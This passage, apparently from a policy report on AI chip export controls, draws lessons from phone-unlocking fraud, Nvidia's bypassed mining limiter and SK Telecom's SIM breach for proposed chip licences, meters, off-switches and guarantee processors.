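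In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder. Fahd hired a developer to write malware, and the bribed employees supplied details of AT&T's computers and installed the malware. It also captured other employees' logins, and eventually Fahd could unlock phones from Pakistan. By AT&T's count, the scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones over seven years and cost the company $201.5 million in payments customers never completed. In 2021 a federal judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison and ordered restitution of $200.6 million.

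Fahd paid more than $1 million in bribes, according to court documents cited in The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. If the total was close to $1 million, the bribes cost about 50 cents a phone, while AT&T lost an average of $106 on each.

Argishti Khudaverdyan, who for a time co-owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles, used stolen employee logins to unlock phones. The IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022) describes how he and others obtained the credentials of more than 50 T-Mobile employees by sending emails that looked like company messages and by deceiving the IT help desk. Between August 2014 and June 2019 he unlocked hundreds of thousands of phones from T-Mobile, Sprint, AT&T and other carriers. He also restored service to phones that carriers had blocked as lost or stolen.

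Khudaverdyan made more than $25 million. A judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to pay $28.5 million in restitution. T-Mobile had noticed his suspicious computer activity and ended his contract in June 2017, but he carried on for two more years.

### Why the release process was worth attacking

In both schemes, the lock on the phone worked as designed. The carriers had assumed that anyone using a staff login would unlock only phones that qualified. Khudaverdyan falsely advertised his unlocks as "official", but they did go through T-Mobile's own systems, and the phones could not distinguish them from authorized unlocks.

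The cases show that the legitimate process for lifting a usage limit can be a very weak part of that limit, but not that it is always the weakest. Prosecutors are more likely to discover a scheme that leaves records on a carrier's computers than a market stall that alters one phone at a time, and neither prosecution shows how many phones people unlocked by other means.

A SIM swap victim loses service and complains, but the owner of an unlocked phone has paid for the unlocking and is happy with it, so the carrier has to find the fraud in its own records. Many owners wanted their phones unlocked, so Fahd and Khudaverdyan could sell the service hundreds of thousands of times.

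Far fewer people own AI accelerators than phones, but each chip is worth much more. At $37,500 a chip, roughly the price in the Russian smuggling case, the 2,400 chips that went through Malaysia would be worth $90 million. An owner with that much equipment under a usage limit could afford a very large bribe. The number of owners who want to bypass the limit would depend on its design. Honest companies would have no reason to bypass a limit that affected only diverted chips, but some might pay for a way around one that also slowed their ordinary work.

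### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest public precedent on a GPU is a limit Nvidia put on gaming cards in 2021. People "mined" the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having computers repeat a calculation called a hash huge numbers of times in return for payment. Graphics cards did this well, so miners and gamers competed for the same cards.

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia's software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about 50%. Nvidia wanted to make the card "less desirable to miners". It also launched a separate range of mining cards that could not drive a display.

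The limiter's main weakness was obvious before the card went on sale. It was in the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) warned that miners would have to defeat only one driver to free every RTX 3060, which would be a class break. Nvidia insisted that the limiter was more than "a driver thing" and also relied on a secure exchange with the card itself.

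Nvidia then accidentally removed the limit in a driver it released to developers. Journalists confirmed on 15 March 2021, 18 days after the card went on sale, that the limit could be lifted, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included" internal code that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* noted that miners would certainly have kept copies.

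The repair took about two months. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May had a revised limiter and did not work with the faulty driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Nvidia could not make the same change to cards it had already sold.

Miners got around the revised version in stages. In August 2021 the mining company NiceHash reached 70% of full speed, which let a card earn 40% more than at the 50% limit. NiceHash announced a full bypass on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that a separate team had confirmed the bypass, which covered every model except two newer ones. Later that month NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on those two, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash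 Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The full bypass therefore came 14 months after the first limited card went on sale and about a year after the revised limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the revised limiter worked at least partly for most of the time Nvidia needed it, a respectable result for a measure meant only to deter miners.

### What the limiter shows about AI chips

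The mining limiter is weak evidence about a limit designed for export control. It had to detect one kind of calculation from the activity the driver could observe, whereas a limit on a chip's running time does not depend on what the chip is calculating. Anyone could buy a gaming card, experiment on it at home and publish the result. NiceHash did its work openly, as a business. Removing an export restriction would carry a risk of prison, although that risk did not stop Fahd or Khudaverdyan from finding customers.

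Nvidia's own mistake is more relevant to AI chips. Engineers need software without the limit to test their products, so the company that enforces a limit can also remove it. One careless release then removes the limit from many devices at once, without any skilled attack. A purpose-built limit would have the same problem if its designer could sign firmware that ignored it. To prevent this, the designer would need to make its test software run only on test chips.

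The proposals for accelerators mostly avoid a limit that somebody can remove once and for all. They use licences that expire.

### Offline licences

O'Gara and colleagues divide offline licensing into licences, meters and throttling (slowing or shutting down the chip when its licence runs out). In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie, who has worked on several of these designs, describes a version that would run on chips' existing security hardware.

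1. A licence provider signs a message stating how much work one particular chip may do.
2. When the chip starts up, or uses up its previous allowance, its firmware looks in the chip's own memory for an unused licence.
3. The firmware checks the signature against the provider's public key. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than the last one used.
4. The firmware adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
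5. If the meter reaches zero and there is no other licence, the chip stops working normally.

The rising licence numbers stop an owner from using the same licence twice, much as 3G's sequence numbers catch replayed challenges. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can collect licences elsewhere and load several in advance.

An authority could not rely on a command to switch a chip off, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to refuse to renew its licence.

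Expiry also limits the value of a corrupt release, because a wrongly issued licence lasts for only one period, while an unlocked phone stays unlocked. However, the authority has to make far more decisions. A million chips on monthly licences would need 12 million renewals a year, while Fahd's scheme unlocked 1.9 million phones over seven years. Staff could not check each renewal by hand, so the software that issues licences and the record of who qualifies would both need strong protection.

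Intel's On Demand product already requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain functions of a chip. That shows this kind of restriction can work commercially, but Intel's customers are businesses with contracts and little reason to attack their own processors.

Some versions slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so a week's work would take nearly two years. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for even finer control, because shutting down a whole chip also interrupts unrelated work.

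### Metering computation

A licence can limit only what a chip can count. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count, all of which reveal something about how the owner is using the chip.

| What the chip counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Clock cycles or energy | How heavily the owner is using the chip |
| Arithmetic operations | The matrix multiplication that AI depends on |
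| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of a model's weights and training data |
| Data exchanged with other chips | Training or running one model across many chips |

Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip already tracks them. The count is enough to enable or disable a chip, which was the design's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the chip is training AI or forecasting weather.

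Limiting the size of a training run is much harder. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A chip doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 4.3 × 10^19 in a day, so 10,000 of them would take about 23 days to reach the EU threshold. Each chip would do only a ten-thousandth of the work, and its meter would show nothing unusual.

Somebody would therefore have to add up the counts without counting any work twice. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this through "compute accounting", in which a company produces verifiable records of everything its chips did. If the records cover the data centre's full capacity, no capacity is left for a secret training run.

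Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach. Ansari considers it the weakest approach against a determined owner, because the counters are meant for finding software faults. It could still suit a country regulating cooperative cloud companies.

No meter can measure what a computation is for. *Resourced Authority* (2026) leaves it to people or systems outside the chip to decide whether somebody caused harm. Petrie and colleagues give the example of software that looks for security flaws, which runs the same way whether its user means to fix the flaws or exploit them.

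### Off-switches built into the chip

A licence check in one piece of firmware is a single point of failure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block would control an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and would disable it without a recent licence.

The exchange reverses the roles in GSM's challenge-response, so the device challenges the authority, which has to prove that it has given permission. Each block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, the same length as GSM's RAND, and the owner passes it to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature.

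The main design keeps no secret in the chip, because a block needs only the authority's public key to check a signature. The owner could measure the chip's power use for years without learning anything that would help forge a licence. This avoids the problem that SIM cards and server processors had, but every chip still depends on one private key held by the authority.

Petrie estimates that each block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret organisation with a large budget, say $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a government that openly takes chips apart is a more ambitious goal.

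Ten thousand identical blocks would give much less protection if they shared a design flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography with some that use none.

The design would be slow to introduce. Petrie notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, new accelerators take longer still to replace old ones, and leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to request its licences, which could worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet.

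### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check what the chip was doing and sign statements about it.

A flexHEG could provide evidence, for example that a company trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as stopping a training run above some size, requiring a safety test at regular intervals, or keeping a finished model from leaving approved machines. Unlike the mining limiter, it would monitor the chip's data from inside the enclosure, where the owner could not easily interfere.

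Users have to trust the enclosure, the factories that make the parts, and whoever signs the rules. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, and say different groups could control the rules, from the chip's owner to a majority of states. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware every three months or so. That would keep security fixes current, but it would give the people who sign the firmware regular control over every chip.

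Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but add that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They expect strong physical protection and good verification methods to take several years. No standards exist for tamper protection suited to AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) states that the guarantee processor must be fast enough for its calculations, and should ideally be able to resist an attacker who gets through the enclosure. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

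Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers might partly avoid a limit on model size by combining several smaller models into one system. They expect flexHEGs to govern only the largest AI projects, because some powerful chips will always be outside the scheme.

### How long the designs would take

Ansari rates metering, embedded off-switches and flexHEGs as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. On that estimate, a programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

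Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one version of flexHEG, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Two years have now passed, and Ansari found no prototype in April 2026, but this is better evidence of how little anyone has invested than of whether the estimate was right. Scher and Thiergart also argue that inspectors with good access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

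Governments are not currently asking for limits on how a device may be used, and the Chip Security Act appears to rule out requiring them. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports a new Nvidia rule for foreign cloud companies, but that rule concerns where GPUs are, not what they may do.

### Wrongful shutdown and stolen keys

An authority with the power to keep chips running can also stop them by mistake. Its servers could fail, a clerk could enter the wrong owner, or a faulty security block could reject a valid licence. Petrie says chip makers can handle faulty blocks with the methods they already use for other components.

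Petrie suggests dealing with lost connections through licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. But in the main design, a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection could not restart its chips until new licences arrived. The 2024 firmware design avoids this by storing licences in memory that survives a power cut.

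A longer licence protects honest owners from interruptions, but it also lets a stolen chip run for longer. Renewing early gives owners more protection without increasing the maximum time a thief could use the chip. If a chip can hold at most 30 days of allowance and its owner tops it up every week, the owner always has at least 23 days left, while a thief gets at most 30. If the owner waited until the licence had almost run out, a short interruption could stop the chip.

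The authority's private key is the other weak point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, lists forged licences as a major risk. Losing the key would be just as serious. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled.

Splitting the key among several custodians, as a chip designer could do with its signing keys, helps protect against both theft and loss. Requiring more custodians to agree lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of loss. The table again assumes three custodians, each with an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen, and adds a 5% chance that each custodian loses its share.

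| Custodians needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the authority cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The same arithmetic applies if the custodians are governments. If all of them must approve each licence, any one can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, but if one approval is enough, each can release whatever chips it likes. A majority is a sensible compromise, but it would not reassure a country that expects to be outvoted. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and rates the idea "speculative" on political grounds.

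Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that stealing one key would not give a thief control of them all. Petrie and colleagues would limit the harm from refusing a licence by giving chips a "baseline ruleset", a minimum set of permissions that no authority could withdraw. A chip without a licence might still work in a small cluster or run a model that regulators had approved in advance. However, an authority could not reliably correct a mistake in rules that owners are free not to update.

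All these measures protect the key and the chip but do little to ensure that the right people get licences. Petrie says that deciding who should get them is outside the scope of the off-switch paper, and O'Gara and colleagues call it primarily a policy question. Engineers can reasonably leave that decision to others, but the two phone-unlocking schemes succeeded at the approval step. Before building a licensing system, an authority would need to decide who can approve a renewal, who checks the approvals, and how an owner can appeal before the chips stop working.

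## Detecting and repairing a break

Researchers broke COMP128 in 1998, and intruders copied the Ki of nearly every SK Telecom customer in 2025, but the mobile networks kept running both times. A copied Ki is useful for fraud only while a network accepts it, and an operator can change what its network accepts without touching anyone's SIM. The operator can also replace a SIM for a few dollars, and it can usually afford the losses in the meantime. An authority overseeing AI chips would have much less of each advantage, but it would deal with far fewer owners and makers.

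### Noticing a copied SIM

An operator can often tell from its own records that someone is using a copied SIM. If a SIM connects in Seoul and again ten minutes later in Busan, about 325 km away, its owner would have had to travel at almost 2,000 km an hour, so there are probably two cards. The test doesn't depend on any secret in the SIM, so it still works after a thief has the Ki.

Such tests reveal the use of a stolen key, not its theft, and they miss an eavesdropper who never connects.

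An operator can also bind a SIM to a handset by recording which phone the SIM belongs in and refusing it in any other. A thief then has to imitate the right phone as well as copy the Ki. SK Telecom already offered this, but only 50,000 customers had signed up when the breach came to light, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"*. Government investigators also found that the company's fraud detection system could not block every kind of cloning.

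Neither control ends fraud. TNS's *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026* quotes an industry survey that put worldwide telecom fraud losses at $41.82 billion in 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. Most of the schemes it names, such as number spoofing, don't require a stolen SIM key. Operators earn enough to tolerate a lot of fraud.

### SK Telecom's recovery

SK Telecom began offering every customer a free new SIM on 28 April 2025, ten days after the theft. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the company had about 1 million cards in stock and needed up to 25 million, and that it was unclear whether its four suppliers could speed up production. Labour was also short. Each replacement took about 15 minutes, and Asia Business Daily's *SKT Can Replace 150,000 SIM Cards per Day* calculated that replacing every card would take at least six months.

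Binding was much faster than replacing cards because it needed only a change in the operator's systems. By 6 May, 24.11 million users had it, while only 1.04 million had new cards, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT: 1.04 Million USIM Replacements*. SK Telecom extended it to all customers on 14 May. At first, customers who signed up could not use their phones abroad, and people queued at airports for new cards instead.

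Binding also fails if the thief has the handset's identifying number, the IMEI. On 19 May investigators said some of these numbers might also have leaked, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of SKT Customer Device ID Leak Raises Concerns Over Cloned Phones*. The day before, SK Telecom had upgraded its fraud detection to compare characteristics of the SIM and the phone, so that it could also block cloned handsets. The final investigation found no sign that the 290,000 IMEIs in question had leaked, but it could check only the period that the surviving logs covered.

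On 12 May SK Telecom introduced a software reset, which eased the shortage of cards. The reset changes part of the identity and authentication data in the SIM, so a copy made from the stolen data no longer works. The customer keeps the same card, along with any contacts and digital certificates stored on it. At first customers had to visit a shop for the reset, which took staff time.

By 19 June SK Telecom had replaced the SIMs of all 9 million customers who had reserved a replacement, at about 170,000 a day. That was a little faster than the estimate, but roughly 15 million lines still had SIMs whose keys the intruders had copied. Binding and fraud detection protect those customers against someone connecting with a cloned card, but not against eavesdropping, which was the purpose of GCHQ's key thefts.

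Many customers do little even when a repair is free. SK Telecom expected only 50% to 60% of the people it notified to come in for a new card, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Secure 10.77 Million USIM Cards by June*. When it invited 200,000 customers to switch to an eSIM on their own phones, about 5,000 had done so by the end of the weekend. *Mind the SIM*, an interview study of 33 people in South Korea, found that participants knew of the breach but rarely did anything to protect themselves. A repair the operator can apply automatically is therefore much more useful than one each customer has to request.

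### What the breach cost

SK Telecom put the cost of a physical SIM at 7,700 won (about $5.50) and that of an eSIM at about 2,750 won. The Korean business news site Bizhankook multiplied the card price by 24.6 million lines to get a maximum cost of 189.4 billion won (about $135 million). The real cost was probably lower, because operators reportedly pay only about 3,000 won for a card and many customers never asked for one.

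In its second-quarter accounts, SK Telecom assumed that every customer would replace their card. It recorded costs of about KRW 250 billion ($180 million) for the replacements and for compensating dealers who had been unable to sign up new customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Hit Hard by Hacking Incident*. It still made an operating profit of KRW 338.3 billion, 37% less than a year earlier.

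Losing customers' trust cost more than replacing their cards. Between April and 14 July, 835,214 subscribers left, and the company's market share fell below 40%. It promised KRW 500 billion in discounts and other benefits to customers who stayed, and cut its annual revenue forecast by KRW 800 billion. SK Telecom (2026) reported that net income for 2025 fell by 73%, to KRW 375.1 billion. The company still made a profit in the year it lost nearly all its customers' keys, and its number of 5G subscribers was growing again by the last quarter.

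### Revoking an eSIM certificate

SK Telecom could act quickly because it issued the SIMs, ran the network and decided which phones to admit. Nobody has that much control over eSIM certificates, which operators worldwide accept.

If a thief steals the key from one eUICC, each operator's download server has to add that chip's certificate to a list of certificates it no longer accepts. This is manageable for one chip but much harder when a flaw affects a whole product line. Security Explorations gives the example of Kigen, which would have to issue millions of new certificates and get each one into the right chip, while every download server would have to list all the old ones.

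Revoking the manufacturer's certificate would take only one entry on each server's revocation list, because every chip certificate that Kigen had signed with it would then fail. But Kigen would still have to replace the same millions of chip certificates, and until it did, servers would reject honest customers' chips as well as stolen identities.

A stolen identity also can't be revoked until somebody notices the theft, and no server appeared to detect it even when Security Explorations used its one stolen identity for several downloads from the same operator. Of the operators the lab tested, only T-Mobile in the United States asked for the chip's identity number before activating a subscription. After the disclosure, a large European operator limited its travel eSIMs to nationals of selected countries, mostly neighbouring ones. That may reduce abuse, but it turns away many honest travellers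 and does not identify a stolen key.

### What replacing accelerators would cost

Replacing accelerators would cost far more than replacing SIMs. The Russian smuggling case suggests a price of about $37,500 a chip, although that figure may include some of the server around it. At that price, one accelerator costs as much as nearly 7,000 of SK Telecom's SIMs.

| Hardware to replace | Number | Price each | Total |
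|---|---|---|---|
| Every SIM on SK Telecom's network | 24.6 million | $5.50 | $135 million |
| The chips smuggled through Malaysia | 2,400 | $37,500 | $90 million |
| GPUs that Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers | 100,000 | $37,500 | $3.75 billion |
| One million accelerators | 1 million | $37,500 | $37.5 billion |

The cost of replacing every SIM of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest operator, would thus pay for only about 3,600 accelerators. In November 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter. Replacing everything sold in that quarter at full price, including equipment other than GPUs, would cost about 800 times as much as replacing the SIMs.

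Full price overstates what replacement would cost the maker, since a chip costs less to make than to buy and older chips are worth less than new ones. The shortage of factory capacity might be a bigger obstacle than the money. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of that, or at least 9 million H100-equivalents. It shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's infographic *Ranked*. Replacing all of Nvidia's share would therefore have taken about nine months of its output, with nothing left for new orders.

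A rule that might require replacing accelerators should also say in advance whether the maker, the owner or the government pays. Otherwise, each would have a reason to argue that the flaw was not serious enough to need a repair. SK Telecom's cybersecurity insurance covered only up to KRW 1 billion, or 0.4% of its second-quarter charge, and the company later raised the limit to KRW 100 billion.

### Other obstacles to repairing accelerators

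Accelerators also stay in use for a long time. Epoch AI gives a likely lifespan of 3 to 6 years, compared with months for the prepaid SIMs in Gemalto's estimate. Rapid growth in total AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, partly makes up for this. If that growth continued and every new chip had the repair, chips sold before the repair would make up about 30% of capacity after one year (1 ÷ 3.3) and 9% after two. However, a flawed chip in a smuggler's data centre would still work as well as before.

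Updating firmware is much cheaper than replacing chips, but the owner has to install the update. A verifier can refuse reports from GPUs with old firmware, just as SK Telecom could refuse a SIM in an unfamiliar phone. This would persuade a cloud company to update if its customers check the GPUs they use. It would have little effect on an isolated data centre that does only its owner's work, and the owner might have sound security reasons for refusing outside software.

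Owners may also have reasons to hide a break. SK Telecom reported its breach late, violating a South Korean rule that since 2024 has required companies to report such incidents within 24 hours. PIPC, the country's privacy regulator, decided to accuse KT of obstructing its investigation and to refer LG Uplus to investigators for tampering with evidence, including by decommissioning affected servers. These large companies depend on their government's goodwill. A foreign owner that had deliberately extracted a chip's key would have even less reason to report it.

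### What makes chips easier to oversee

Some of the differences favour chip governance. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. An authority could arrange repairs for a large share of the world's AI capacity by dealing with these five companies, while SK Telecom had to reach more than 20 million people. However, these companies are the least likely to smuggle chips, and Epoch AI does not explicitly include smuggled chips in its ownership estimates.

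AI chips also have few makers. A firmware update from Nvidia alone could cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, whereas Security Explorations reports that 74 accredited sites could create eUICC identities as of July 2025. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023, but warns that this concentration may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own factories.

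Large data centres are also hard to hide. Ten thousand GPUs that each draw 700 watts use 7 megawatts before cooling, which shows up on electricity meters, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared site. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often such checks raise false alarms. A smuggler's 2,400 chips would draw less than 2 megawatts, which might pass for the power use of an ordinary factory.

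After someone copies a chip's key, power readings and inspections still provide evidence, as an operator's connection records do after someone steals a SIM's Ki. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which depends on the chip being secure. If one of the separate monitoring devices they propose failed, an authority could replace it without replacing the accelerator, though engineers have not yet built and tested many of these devices.

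Chip governance can probably tolerate some losses too, depending on its purpose. If the aim is to stop a rival from building a very large cluster, a few dozen compromised chips matter little. Ansari argues that protection only needs to make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and other private groups, and to leave detectable evidence when a government attacks its own chips. Even a government could not plausibly take apart thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

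That argument is sound for attacks that unlock one chip at a time. It is weaker for attestation, because many fake machines can use one extracted key. An authority that wants to tolerate small losses there needs a register of individual chips.

### What a chip needs before it is sold

SK Telecom's reset worked because the SIMs in customers' phones could accept new authentication data. An AI chip also needs a means of repair built in before it is sold, starting with firmware that its maker can update. GSMA's specification recommends that an eUICC support operating system updates ("SHOULD support") but does not require it. The specification requires any update mechanism to be secure and leaves the design to the maker. In July 2025 Security Explorations reported a weakness in Kigen's mechanism that could let an attacker alter a card's firmware. Independent testers should therefore attack an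 AI chip's update process before the chip goes on sale.

Updates cannot change cryptography built into a chip's circuits, so the maker could build in a second algorithm, based on different mathematical principles, in case the first becomes outdated.

A chip also has to reject old firmware after a repair. The old version still carries the maker's valid signature, so an owner who wanted the flaw back could reinstall it. GSMA replaced its eSIM test subscription in June 2025, but Security Explorations was still using the old one on 23 July. Security Explorations lost access only because a test disabled the card, and its contract would otherwise have let it continue until January 2026. An accelerator can block old firmware by keeping a counter that only goes up and refusing to run any version with a lower number. The owner then cannot go back to the old version if an update turns out to be faulty,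 so the maker has to test updates thoroughly before advancing the counter.

Spare keys would let a chip change its identity without returning to the factory. The maker could put two identity keys in each chip, certify both and keep the second inactive until the first had to be replaced. This would help if a thief stole factory records of the first set of keys, provided no copy of the second set had ever been stored in the same place. It would help much less against an owner who can extract keys from the chip, because the same method would probably reveal both. An authority might therefore want an inspector present when a chip changes keys, much as SK Telecom's customers went to a shop for the reset.

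A revocation plan should limit how many honest owners lose their certificates at once. Suppose a maker sells a million chips and signs all their certificates with one intermediate key. If someone steals that key, revoking it invalidates all million certificates. If the maker uses a different key for each batch of 10,000 chips, revoking one key affects only 1% of them. Where the risk allows, owners should also get replacement certificates before the old ones stop working. SK Telecom followed a similar order when it used binding to protect customers while they waited for new cards.

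Finally, the maker, the owner and the authority have to agree on what happens when a chip fails a check. The agreement should set a deadline for explaining the failure, specify when an inspector may visit, and give the owner a way to appeal. It also has to cover cases where the owner does not respond. Baker and colleagues note that rules could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

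The agreement can also give owners a reason to report compromised chips rather than hide them. SK Telecom's customers had nothing to lose by asking for a free SIM. A chip maker could promise a free replacement to any owner who promptly reports a compromised chip and hands it in. At $37,500 each, 100 replacements a year would cost $3.75 million, which is small next to the maker's sales. The maker could not afford to do this after a class break, which affects a whole product line, so in that case the agreement would have to rely on firmware updates, new certificates and inspections.
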